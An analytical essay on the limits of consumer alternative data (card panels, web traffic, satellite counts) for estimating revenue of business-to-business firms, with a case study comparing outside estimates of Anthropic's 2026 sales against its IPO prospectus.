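# What consumer-facing alternative data misses about compute-intensive and business-to-business firms

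## What consumer panels measure, and why they need many small buyers

Alternative data is information about a company that comes from neither its own reports nor market prices. Typical examples are card payments, app use and satellite images of car parks. Investors buy such data to estimate a company's sales before the company announces them, and academic researchers use it to study what managers knew and when. Most of it records what consumers buy, which shops they visit, and which apps and websites they open. It therefore contains little about companies that sell computing power or software to other companies. An AI-run organization is a firm or other body in which AI systems make most of the decisions and do most of the daily work. If such an organization dealt mainly with other firms and their software, alternative data would contain even less about it.

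Several of the main sources are consumer panels, in which a data firm records the purchases, phone activity or browsing of a sample of people and scales up the results to estimate a company's total. Card panels hold the payments of a few million cardholders, with names removed. App panels log which apps people open on a sample of phones. Phone-location data show how many devices enter a shop or mall. Web-traffic services estimate visits to a site, partly from the browsing of people who have agreed to share it.

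Some sources record an intention to shop or a by-product of shopping instead of a purchase. Froot, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *What do measures of real-time corporate sales tell us about earnings surprises*, used signals from about 50 million US phones, tablets and desktop computers. For each retailer and week, they counted every event that suggested a person meant to visit one of the retailer's shops, such as a search for driving directions to a Walmart.

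Satellite data follow a similar logic to consumer panels, with a sample of stores standing in for all of a retailer's stores. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, took daily counts of parked cars and parking spaces at individual US stores and averaged them over each quarter. They kept only stores with images in both that quarter and the same quarter a year earlier, then divided each retailer's total cars by its total spaces to get a fill rate. They used growth in the fill rate as a signal of growth in trade. The images covered 58% of the average retailer's stores. The satellites pass over at roughly the same time each day, between late morning and early afternoon, so the images miss evening shoppers. They also miss cars in underground or multi-storey car parks and cars hidden by clouds, trees or shadows.

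### How card payments become a revenue estimate

Card data come closest to measuring sales directly. *Real-time revenue and firm disclosure* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in full. It uses data on 1.6 billion card sales, worth $69.9 billion, made between 2012 and early 2016. The data came from a company that supplies financial software to large banks, including five of the ten largest in the United States.

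Card records show merchant names, which the analyst has to match to listed companies. Blankespoor and colleagues dropped cash withdrawals, salaries and transfers, removed punctuation and endings such as "inc" from the merchant names, and compared the results with the names of listed companies and the subsidiaries in their annual filings. They attributed payments to Seattle's Best Coffee to its parent, Starbucks, but not payments to Seattle's Best Locksmith. When a name fitted more than one company, they kept the closest match. They discarded any company if more than a fifth of its matched spending was in categories that didn't fit its industry.

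The analyst then totals the matched payments from the start of the quarter and scales the total up twice:

implied quarterly revenue = (panel sales so far ÷ usual share of the quarter's sales made by this date) ÷ usual share of reported revenue that the panel captures

Suppose a panel records $5 million of a retailer's sales in the first three weeks of a quarter. In past years, the retailer made 20% of its quarterly sales in those weeks, so the panel should record $25 million by the end of the quarter. If panel sales have typically equalled 1% of the retailer's reported revenue, the implied revenue for the quarter is $2.5 billion.

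The last step is to divide panel sales by the share of revenue the panel captures, which must be estimated separately for each company. Panel sales averaged 1.31% of reported revenue in this sample, but the lower quartile was 0.23% and the upper quartile 1.76%. An analyst who applied the average to a company at the lower quartile would estimate its revenue at less than a fifth of the true figure. The bank customers in a panel differ from a company's customers as a whole in where they live, what they earn and which shops they prefer, and only the company's own past reports show by how much.

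Quarterly panel sales had a correlation of 0.78 with reported revenue, but the companies ranged so widely in size that a panel could produce a high correlation just by separating large retailers from small ones. Comparing the card estimates with stock analysts' forecasts is a harder test. In half of all company-weeks, the card-implied figure was more than 21% above or more than 14% below the analysts' consensus. Analysts seldom misjudge a retailer's quarterly sales by that much, so a good part of the gap was probably noise in the card estimate. The gap still contained information, because companies with higher card-implied sales relative to forecasts later reported better revenue surprises and earned higher stock returns.

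Card records also let analysts split sales into their causes. Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, used a panel of about 2.3 million US cardholders to break each company's weekly sales into new customers, repeat orders per customer and average order value. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, for example, 2,086 people placed a first order in one week of January 2017 and together placed another 137 orders before the week ended. At about $247 an order, their purchases came to roughly $549,000. This breakdown can show whether a fall in sales comes from fewer new buyers or from smaller baskets. It depends on having many customers to count, and every forecasting model they examined was less accurate where the customer base was highly volatile. They recommend wider uncertainty bands for companies with smaller and more volatile customer bases.

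### How sales between firms break the method

The card method works only if the company's buyers are in the panel, the payment record names the company that made the sale, and revenue comes from many small purchases, so that a sample of buyers resembles the whole. McDonald's meets all three conditions. It sells to a large part of the population under its own name, and its average payment in the data of Blankespoor and colleagues was $8.73, close to the $8.35 per visit in consumer reports.

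Business-to-business (B2B) sales are usually made under contract, and the buyer pays an invoice, often weeks later and from a company bank account that a panel of individuals' cards and accounts does not include. Blankespoor and colleagues used the delay to check their sample. Companies in their consumer industries collected what customers owed them 32.58 times a year on average, against 6.04 times in other industries, or about 11 days' sales outstanding compared with 60. Card payments reach the seller in two or three days, so the researchers took the quick turnover as a sign that their companies made few sales on credit to other businesses.

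Official payment statistics show roughly how much money moves outside the card networks. The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* covers US payments by card, by cheque and through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries most ordinary bank transfers. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) publishes similar figures for the euro area.

| Area and period | Payment type | Number (billions) | Value (trillions) | Share of value | Average payment |
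|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Cards | 187.7 | $11.50 | 8% | $61 |
| | ACH transfers | 39.7 | $104.06 | 74% | $2,622 |
| | Cheques | 9.2 | $24.45 | 17% | $2,653 |
| Euro area, second half of 2025 | Cards | 47.8 | €1.8 | 1.5% | €39 |
| | Credit transfers | 17.8 | €108.9 | 92% | about €6,100 |
| | Direct debits | 11.7 | €5.6 | 5% | about €480 |

Cards made up 79% of US payments by number and 8% by value. Their share by value would be even lower if the Federal Reserve's totals included wire transfers, which are used mainly for large financial transactions.

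These totals combine payments by firms and households. Wages, pensions and mortgage payments also go by bank transfer, and some firms pay small bills by card. The ECB notes only that transfers between corporations contribute significantly to the high value of credit transfers. In the US, Nacha, the association that governs the ACH network, counts B2B payments separately. Its *B2B Payments on ACH Network Increase 10% in Third Quarter* (2025) puts their value at $16 trillion in three months, 69% of the value of all payments on the network. That is more than the value of US card payments in a whole year. There were nearly 2.1 billion of these B2B payments, averaging about $7,600, and Nacha (2026) put the number for all of 2025 at close to 8.1 billion, almost 10% more than the year before. In a survey with 223 responses from the United States and Canada, the AFP (2025), a professional association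 for corporate finance staff, found that organizations still made 26% of their B2B payments by cheque.

Payment value is a loose guide to sales, because firms also transfer money to repay loans, pay taxes and move cash among their own accounts. We therefore can't use these figures to calculate what fraction of B2B revenue a card panel misses. But they do show that a method limited to card data covers at most a small part of total payment value, the part where consumer purchases are most common.

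Even when a payment enters a panel, it may appear under the wrong company's name. Many software companies sell through resellers, and some sell through cloud marketplaces, where a cloud provider's customers buy other firms' software and pay for it on their cloud bill. An analyst who matches merchant names would credit these sales to the reseller or cloud provider instead of the company that made the software. Consumer data have a milder form of this problem when people subscribe to a service through their phone's app store.

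Households and corporations both buy Microsoft 365, one of the services in the panel that Kim and colleagues used. A household pays by card in small, regular amounts, and the payment record names Microsoft. A corporation that licenses the software for thousands of employees signs a contract, often through a reseller, and pays by transfer. Card data might therefore track household sales well but still be a poor guide to the product's total revenue.

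### Sampling error with a few large customers

Even if a panel included companies and every payment record identified the true seller, a few large contracts would still make its estimates unreliable. Elementary sampling theory gives the size of the error.

Suppose a firm has total revenue R and customer i accounts for a share sᵢ of it. Each customer enters the panel independently with probability p. The analyst estimates R by adding up the revenue from customers in the panel and dividing by p. This estimate is right on average, because each customer is included with probability p and, if included, has its revenue multiplied by 1/p.

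Any one estimate will differ from that average. Customer i adds sᵢR/p to the estimate with probability p and adds nothing otherwise, so its contribution has a variance of

(sᵢR/p)² × p(1 − p) = R² × sᵢ² × (1 − p)/p

Customers enter independently, so their variances add. Taking the square root of the sum and dividing by R gives the relative standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth as a fraction of the truth:

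relative standard error = √[ ((1 − p)/p) × Σsᵢ² ]

The first part of the expression, (1 − p)/p, depends only on the panel and equals 99 when p = 1%. The second part, the sum of squared shares Σsᵢ², depends only on the firm and measures customer concentration, or how much revenue rests on a few customers. It is close to zero for a firm with millions of equal buyers and equals one for a firm with a single customer. Solving for p gives the panel needed for a chosen error e: p = Σsᵢ² ÷ (Σsᵢ² + e²).

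| The firm's customers | Sum of squared shares | Standard error with a 1% panel | Panel needed for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million equal buyers | 0.0000001 | 0.3% | 0.004% of customers |
| 100,000 equal buyers | 0.00001 | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 equal buyers | 0.001 | 31% | 29% |
| Five with 5% of revenue each, the rest tiny | 0.0125 | 111% | 83% |

For a firm with ten million equal buyers, a 1% panel is more than enough, since a sample of about 400 buyers would bring the error down to 5%. For the firm with five large customers, the 111% error is a minimum, because the other customers can only add to the sum of squares. The 83% coverage is a minimum for the same reason. A data firm with records on five-sixths of a supplier's customers would have something close to the supplier's own sales ledger.

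The standard error of 111% comes mostly from rare, large overestimates. About 95% of the time, a 1% panel includes none of the five large customers, and the estimate comes out near 75% of true revenue. If the panel includes one of them, the analyst multiplies that customer's payments by 100 and gets an estimate nearly six times true revenue. An outsider with a single estimate and no customer list could not easily tell which had happened.

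Members of a real panel often share a bank, a region or an income group, so they don't enter the panel independently, as the formula assumes. Their spending then moves together, which makes the error larger than the formula implies.

### What calibration can repair

The formula applies when the analyst scales up panel sales using p alone. Calibrating against past reported revenue gives a better estimate. If the panel has too many young people, or if many of a shop's customers pay in cash, panel sales will be a biased fraction of revenue, but that fraction may be steady from one quarter to the next. If it is, dividing panel sales by it removes the bias. Calibration also removes some of the sampling error, because the same customers tend to stay in or out of the panel, so the fraction already reflects their presence or absence.

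Calibrating a panel to a firm's total revenue cannot show what customers outside the panel do next. Suppose a firm earns $75 million a quarter from small buyers and $25 million from five contracts, none of them in the panel. The panel captures 1% of the small buyers' spending, or $0.75 million, which is 0.75% of the firm's revenue. An analyst who divides panel sales by 0.75% gets the correct total of $100 million. The next quarter, the contracts double in value while small buyers' spending stays the same. Panel sales and the estimate are unchanged, but revenue rises to $125 million. The calibrated estimate is accurate only while the contracts grow at the same rate as the rest of the business, and large contracts begin, expand and end in jumps.

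Calibrating a panel also requires known revenue figures. Listed companies publish theirs on a fixed schedule. O'Reilly's *Alternative Data in Private Markets*, a chapter of a handbook for investors, points out that private companies disclose much less, so outsiders often lack the "ground truth" to check an alternative source against. When a private company sells under contract to a few other firms, an analyst has neither a representative sample nor a record of past revenue to correct it.

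### Why the validation studies chose retailers

The published evidence that these data track company performance comes largely from retailers and other consumer businesses, which the researchers chose deliberately. Blankespoor and colleagues studied 243 companies over 2,602 company-quarters, all in five groups of consumer industries such as retailing, restaurants and clothing. They chose companies whose card sales were likely to make up a meaningful part of revenue.

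Froot and colleagues studied 50 large US chains with combined American revenue of $1.2 trillion in 2014. Because the device signals recorded an intention to visit a shop, the sample included only retailers that earn most of their money in their own physical shops, and it excluded online shops, restaurants and telecommunications companies. Growth in store-visit signals explained 39% of the variation in quarterly revenue growth. Part of that fit may be seasonal, since both shop visits and sales rise before Christmas. When the researchers compared retailers with one another within each quarter, the signals explained 23% of the variation on average, which is still substantial for data gathered entirely from outside the companies.

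Katona and colleagues studied satellite images of car parks at 67,078 stores belonging to 44 major US retailers between 2011 and 2017, with 4.7 million daily observations. They wanted to know what happens in the stock market when only some investors can afford a new source of information. People had long counted cars to judge a shop's trade (Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, did so from a plane), but satellites made it possible every day and across the country, for clients who could pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The method needs customers who drive to the seller. A fall in fill rates, the share of parking spaces occupied, was an especially strong sign of a poor quarter. In the three days around earnings announcements, retailers with an abnormal fall did worse than the market by nearly 3%, and those with an abnormal rise beat it by 1.6%.

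Kim and colleagues' newer panel is broader, with 966 companies in 25 industries, but its largest groups are restaurants (192 companies), grocers (111), and clothing and accessories (109). The median company's average order was about $50.

It was reasonable for the four studies to sample companies that their data could describe, but none drew its sample from companies that sell mainly to other firms. A correlation of 0.78 for retailers therefore does not show how accurate card data is for a supplier of business software or computing power.

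### The reliability of web-traffic estimates

Business customers also visit their suppliers' websites, so web traffic data could help with the payment problem, but the figures sold by Similarweb and Semrush are the output of statistical models, not counts of visits. Both companies combine the browsing of panel members with other signals, filter out apparent anomalies and fill gaps with predictions. Their estimates cover a very large number of sites, and researchers in economics, marketing and finance rely on them. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines whether such figures preserve sudden changes. The paper cites an earlier comparison by Jansen and colleagues, which covered 86 websites and found statistically significant differences in total visits, unique visitors and time spent between Similarweb's figures and those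 of Google Analytics, a tool site owners use to measure their own traffic.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan examined two search engine outages in May 2024, Google's on the 1st and Bing's on the 23rd. Each outage should have reduced the number of people who reached other websites through that search engine. Neither was clearly visible in Similarweb's daily figures for 7,791 heavily visited sites. The authors acknowledge that this is only suggestive. The outages were short, and a daily total would dilute a loss of a few hours.

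They then worked out how modelling could erase or distort such an event. A service may smooth its figures by publishing a weighted average of actual traffic and a prediction from past traffic. If the prediction has a weight of 40% and does not react to the event, a fall of 100 visits appears as a fall of 60. A service may also use one traffic source to estimate another. If its estimate of visits from Bing depends partly on visits from Google, a Google outage that sends people to Bing can show up as a decline in both. An event can also change how the panel's behaviour relates to everyone else's, which makes the scaling from panel to population inaccurate.

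In a simulation, the authors had a policy change reduce one website's true traffic by about 116 visits, then processed the same traffic under three sets of rules. The resulting figures implied a loss of 68, a loss of 170 and a gain of 34. The authors picked the rules to produce these outcomes, so the numbers illustrate what can go wrong and do not measure the error of either company, whose models are secret. They advise using the estimates for description and for comparing sites, but not for inferring the effect of an event without independent validation.

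Website visits are a weaker guide to sales for a supplier of computing or software than for a shop. A consumer who opens a shop's website may be about to buy, but an engineer who reads a supplier's technical manual may work for a customer of any size or for no customer at all. Once a customer's programs connect directly to the supplier's service, they can also run up large bills without anyone opening a web page.

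## Anthropic's sales as outsiders estimated them and as its prospectus reported them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, earns most of its money from other firms, largely from requests that their programs send to the models. For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge how fast its sales were growing from card data, usage estimates and records of business payments, with no published accounts to compare them with. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. A week later it added third-quarter results in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outsiders' estimates for a private company that sells mainly to businesses can seldom be checked against published accounts.

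### Three outside measures

Indagari, a firm that analyses card transactions, has a panel of about 28 million US consumers, more than ten times the size of the panel Kim and colleagues used. According to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), Indagari found that the number of consumers paying for Claude and the revenue from them both grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. The panel covers subscriptions and card purchases of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. It leaves out firms that pay from a company bank account and consumers outside the United States, and it probably also misses subscriptions bought through a phone's app store. The panel can show the direction of sales but not their absolute level.

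Usage estimates count free and paying chatbot users equally and miss programs that call a model directly. In June, Sensor Tower, which estimates app and web use, published data showing Claude growing on every platform but still far behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had passed a billion monthly users in May. According to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese financial news article on the prospectus, Anthropic books the cost of computing for free users as a sales and marketing expense. More visits can therefore raise its costs well before they bring in revenue. Anthropic had fewer users than OpenAI but more revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion.

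The third measure comes from business payments. Ramp supplies companies with corporate cards and bill-payment software, and it publishes a monthly index of how many of its US customers pay for AI. The index covered more than 50,000 businesses at the start of 2026 and more than 85,000 by October. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product. It identifies those products from merchant names and from line items on receipts and bills.

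Ramp (2026) found that 19.5% of the businesses paid Anthropic in January, up from 16.7% in December. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that the share reached 34.4% in April, passing OpenAI's for the first time. In June, Ramp changed its method to capture more of what large companies spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put the share for May at 41%, up 2.5 percentage points from April. April's share under the new method must therefore have been 38.5%, four points above the figure first published, so growth rates that span the change are unreliable.

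The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that the adoption figures leave out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it buys. Ramp adds that employees sometimes use personal accounts for work.

### What the prospectus reported

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The fourth-quarter 2025 figure in the table below is the full-year total minus the $2.545 billion that *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives for the first nine months. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

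| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.382 | 76% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.040 | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 | 132% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 | 47% |

Most of this revenue is usage-based, so customers pay for the tokens they consume instead of a fixed fee. In the first half of 2026, usage brought in $13.064 billion (80%) and subscriptions $3.222 billion (20%). The subscription figure combines personal plans with the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations, and the prospectus doesn't separate them. Consumer subscriptions therefore made up less than a fifth of first-half revenue, and possibly much less. Over the first nine months, the split between usage and subscriptions was 79% to 21%.

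Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly $7.8 billion, up from about 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue and records the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. A source told Axios that Anthropic's revenue would be 6–10% lower if it did the same, which would still leave it well ahead of OpenAI.

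Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried (2026), *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. That share was about $8.3 billion, or $1.7 billion per customer on average, which is as much as nine million people on the $20-a-month Claude Pro plan would pay over the same nine months. No customer exceeded 10% of revenue, but three cloud providers handled 48% of sales, so at least one of them handled 16% or more. Anthropic therefore evidently counts the firm that uses Claude as the customer in the prospectus, not the cloud provider that bills it. An outsider with a complete record of payments into Anthropic's bank accounts would instead see about half of the money coming from three payers.

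Below the top five, about 250 customers spent over $10 million in the year to September, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million, and more than 11,900 spent at least $100,000, up from about 950 a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### The most a card panel could cover

Consumer card data could cover more than subscription revenue, because Indagari also records tokens that people buy by card, which count as usage-based revenue. Customer size gives a firmer limit on what the data could cover. According to Sacra's account of the amendment, customers who spent $100,000 or more supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September. Very few individuals put $100,000 a year on their own cards for AI, so consumer purchases must fall almost entirely within the remaining 26%.

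That 26%, about $9.2 billion, came from approximately 40 million customers. They paid an average of $230 a year, close to the $240 that twelve months of Claude Pro would cost, which suggests that many are individuals on the basic plan. But the group also includes small firms, customers outside the United States and people who pay through an app store or a cloud bill. The share a US card panel could represent, even with perfect scaling, was therefore well below 26% and probably below 20%.

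Indagari's panel includes roughly a tenth of US adults. If all the small customers had been American consumers with cards, the payments in the panel would have come to about 3% of Anthropic's revenue. That would be high coverage for a retailer, more than twice the average in the data of Blankespoor and colleagues. But a retailer's other customers resemble those in the panel, while at least 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from organisations of a kind that no consumer panel contains.

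### Growth rates compared

None of the outside measures covers exactly the same months as Anthropic's quarterly results. The company's run rate, its recent revenue converted to an annual figure, is the closest match to Indagari's period in the early part of the year. Sacra puts the run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, and SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that it had reached $47 billion in May. For the later part of the year, Ramp's figures for May and August fall in the middle of the second and third quarters.

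| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers paying for Claude, and revenue from them (Indagari) | January to mid-May 2026 | about 75% |
| Share of businesses paying Anthropic, old method (Ramp) | January to April 2026 | 76% |
| Anthropic's run rate | End of 2025 to May 2026 | about 420% |
| Share of businesses paying Anthropic, new method (Ramp) | May to August 2026 | 6% |
| AI spending per employee at the top 1% of businesses (Ramp) | May to the average of July–September 2026 | 25% |
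| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 47% |

Every measure rose when revenue did, but by much less. An analyst who applied Indagari's growth to the $9 billion run rate would have expected about $16 billion in May, a third of the true figure. Indagari never offered its data for such estimates, but The Next Web presented the trend as a challenge to the view that Anthropic's strength lay only with developers and large firms, a view the prospectus supports.

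The panel may still have been right about consumers. If total revenue grew about fivefold while consumer spending grew by three-quarters, consumers' share of revenue would have fallen by about two-thirds. But subscriptions as a whole rose from 17% of revenue in 2025 to 20% in the first half of 2026. Business plans or spending by consumers abroad could have grown fast enough to make up the difference, or the panel could have understated the growth in consumer spending. Without separate figures for personal plans, outsiders can't tell which happened, so they can't check the card data even for the part of the business it covered.

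Ramp's adoption share also fell short because much of the growth came from existing customers, each of which counts as one adopter however much it spends. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as approximately 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. The company excludes personal subscriptions from that calculation, but if the ratio held for all revenue, existing customers would account for about 70% of the growth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

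The number of users is also a poor guide to revenue, because spending varies widely between people who use Claude at work. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much.

### How far the Ramp index fills the gap

Ramp's data are still the best public attempt to observe this kind of spending. They include invoices and bank transfers as well as cards, and Ramp notes that invoices make up most of its payment volume. An itemised bill shows what a firm bought as well as whom it paid. The data also avoid two of the problems with consumer panels, which miss business customers and their larger bills.

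The coverage is also large. Ramp (2026) found that in the last quarter of 2025 its customers spent $260 million on companies that host and serve AI models. That was 60% of what they spent on querying the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity directly, so those five received about $433 million. If all of it had gone to Anthropic, it would have equalled 21% of Anthropic's $2.04 billion revenue that quarter. OpenAI certainly received a large part, which suggests the true share was nearer a tenth, though the $433 million may exclude subscriptions. A tenth would be several times the coverage of a typical card panel. But if a firm gets a quarter of its revenue from its five largest customers, the sampling formula gives a typical error of at least 34% even when the sample includes one customer in ten.

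Ramp's spending data gave early warning of the third-quarter slowdown, when Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in the second quarter. The data showed that the top 1% of firms by AI spending per employee cut that spending in August, and Fortune (2026) reported the fall on 9 September, almost eight weeks before Anthropic published its results. The median firm in this group spent $9,873 per employee in July, $8,568 in August and $9,568 in September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributed the slowdown mainly to falling prices. The amendment partly supports him, since price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan, 2026).

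This was a single success, and the match was loose. By SaaStr's calculation, Anthropic's revenue was still growing by 3–4% a month in August and September, when spending by Ramp's heaviest users was below its July level. The spending figure covers all AI suppliers, so it could fall while Anthropic's sales rose.

Ramp also has data on business AI spending that card panels cannot provide. It caught the shift from OpenAI to Anthropic early. Axios' *The AI spending flip* reported in March that Anthropic was taking more than 73% of spending by Ramp customers buying AI for the first time, up from half ten weeks before. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and customer service for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. On 30 November, Ramp reported that people still direct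 and supervise most of the AI use its customers pay for.

#### What the index counts as equal

The headline number is still a count of firms, so a business that buys one $20 seat adds as much to Anthropic's adoption share as a business with an eight-figure contract. Ramp recognised the problem and in June shifted its focus to spending per employee, partly because it expected the share of businesses using AI to approach 100%. In September the median firm that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee, compared with $9,568 in the top 1%. Kharazian notes that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most new adopters spend little, so a rise in adoption adds very little revenue. SaaStr estimates that it would take about 600 median firms to replace one heavy spender of the same size.

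The per-employee figures only partly correct for this, because Ramp reports the median within each group. If the largest spender in the top 1% doubled its bill, the published number would not change.

#### Which firms are in the sample

Ramp describes its customers as faster-growing and keener on technology than the average US business, and its typical customer is larger than most US firms. Software startups make up less than a tenth of its active customers, which also include dentists, schools and builders. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's index with a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau. Ramp found that 55.9% of its businesses paid for AI in September, while 19.8% of firms in the Census survey had used AI in a business function during two weeks of the spring. The dates and questions differ, but payment is the stricter test, since a firm can use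 AI without paying for it. Ramp's higher figure is therefore due in large part to its mix of customers. FRED Blog nevertheless reported the index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI.

This tilt partly helps in estimating Anthropic's sales, because the technology firms that spend most on Claude are well represented. But Kharazian describes the top 1% as highly correlated and largely made up of venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. If startup funding fell sharply, many of them would cut spending at the same time, and Ramp's figures would probably fall further than Anthropic's revenue from banks, manufacturers and other large corporations.

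#### Marketplace and usage-based purchases

Ramp's published method includes no rule for purchases through cloud marketplaces. SaaStr, writing about an earlier edition of the index, argued that most business use of Google's AI falls under existing cloud contracts and is never charged to a corporate card, and that the same is true of the AI services on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The argument is weaker for invoices, because a firm that pays its Amazon bill through Ramp leaves a record there. Ramp's software could recognise Claude if the bill lists it on a separate line, but not if the bill shows only a total for cloud services. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud marketplaces, and outsiders don't know how much of that the index captures.

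Usage-based purchases are easier to follow when the customer buys directly. The adoption share does not reflect the size of these purchases, but spending per employee includes the full amount of each bill. Ramp also has a product that connects to customers' accounts with AI companies and imports their token use and costs. The firms that use it are a smaller, self-selected group, and Ramp cautions that they do not represent all the AI spending on its platform.

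The token series is also unsteady. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, total token spending rose 8.9% and Anthropic's share of it rose from 51.3% to 60.5%, which implies that spending on Anthropic rose 28% and spending on OpenAI fell 14%. But when Kharazian compared all of October with all of September, spending on Anthropic was up 0.5% and spending on OpenAI was up 2.1%. Both comparisons could be right, since single weeks can be unusual, but an investor who used the weekly data would have drawn a very different conclusion about both companies.

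### Token counts from OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets software developers use many companies' AI models through one service, and it publishes how many tokens each model processes. Its counts include small developers and firms in any country, and they measure use directly, before it is billed. They leave out requests that customers send straight to Anthropic or through a cloud provider, which together make up most of Anthropic's business.

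OpenRouter's counts gave an early sign of developers' preferences. According to AI Directory, OpenRouter last ranked OpenAI above Anthropic in December 2025, four months before the two changed places in Ramp's index. In March, by Axios' figures, OpenAI was still on pace for $25 billion in annual revenue, against Anthropic's $19 billion. Developers can switch models on OpenRouter in minutes, so it makes sense that they moved before companies with contracts did.

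By August the token ranking suggested the opposite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was third for the week ending 18 August and Claude Opus 5 was ninth, although Anthropic had the higher revenue. The gap is largely due to price. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by as much as 80% at the end of July, according to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, another Chinese news article. Prices varied even within Anthropic's range, where a million tokens of output cost $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1. Sacra repeats OpenRouter's own warning that token volume does not translate directly into requests, users or spending.

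Outsiders could solve this by multiplying tokens by price if they knew the price. Customers get discounts for large contracts, for work that can wait and for text the model has already processed, so the average they pay is far below the list price. In Ramp's data, that average was $0.73 per million Anthropic tokens in late September and $0.61 in late October. In an index from another firm, Ornn, it was above $1.70 in mid-September and later $0.83. The two September estimates differ by a factor of more than two, so revenue calculated from tokens would be just as uncertain.

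Over longer periods, token counts can give a rough idea of scale. Goldman Sachs used data from OpenRouter and a second source to estimate in late September that total token use had grown about 18-fold since December, and that use of the most advanced models had grown half as fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.3 times that of the fourth quarter of 2025. The estimate for advanced models is close to that, perhaps partly by luck, since it covers the whole market and prices fell over the same months.

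### Whether better collection could close the gap

The gap may reflect what data vendors have chosen to collect. Business payments also leave records in banks, accounting software and bill-payment services, and Ramp has shown that a company with access to such records can turn them into a useful index within weeks of each month's end. Investors also want such data. Kharazian writes that hedge funds regularly ask to buy Ramp's, and that when he asks what they would use instead, they usually show him a messy dataset with no stated source or method. He is surprised at how little is available even to firms willing to pay millions.

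This response is partly right. A vendor that combined several payment platforms would cover more of Anthropic's customers than Ramp does, and itemised bills would show some of the Anthropic sales that now appear under a cloud provider's name. For a supplier with thousands of medium-sized business customers, such a panel might work about as well as card data do for a retailer.

Ramp, however, refuses to sell its data. A payment company has good reason to be careful with its customers' records, because those customers are the firms whose purchases investors want to see. Consumer panels protect people by removing their names and combining millions of records. That protection fails when five customers supply a quarter of a company's revenue, because an estimate accurate enough to follow total sales would reveal what individual firms were spending. Ramp says it applies statistical methods to ensure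 that no one business distorts its results. Those methods make sense for an index of the economy, but they suppress the changes that matter most to Anthropic's revenue.

Vendors that sell estimates of business spending appear to underestimate the largest accounts. 许 cites YipitData, which sells data to investors, as finding that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August. The prospectus implies a share of at least 74% for the year, because the 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 supplied that much and were only 0.03% of all customers. YipitData may count only some kinds of customer, which would make the figures hard to compare. If it counts all of them, its data miss a large part of what the biggest customers spend.

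A panel that collected more payments would also still need to be calibrated. Until October 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could work out from official figures what fraction of its revenue any panel captured. The best outside figure for the level of sales came from a leak. *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary by the share-trading platform Augment, used press reports that put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, within 1.5% of the $4.731 billion that Anthropic later filed. Analysts can now calibrate a business panel against seven quarters of reported revenue. Ramp's series will be hard to fit to those figures because Ramp changed its method in June and the number of firms in its sample grew by about two-thirds during the year.

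## Computing contracts revealed in the filings of suppliers and investors

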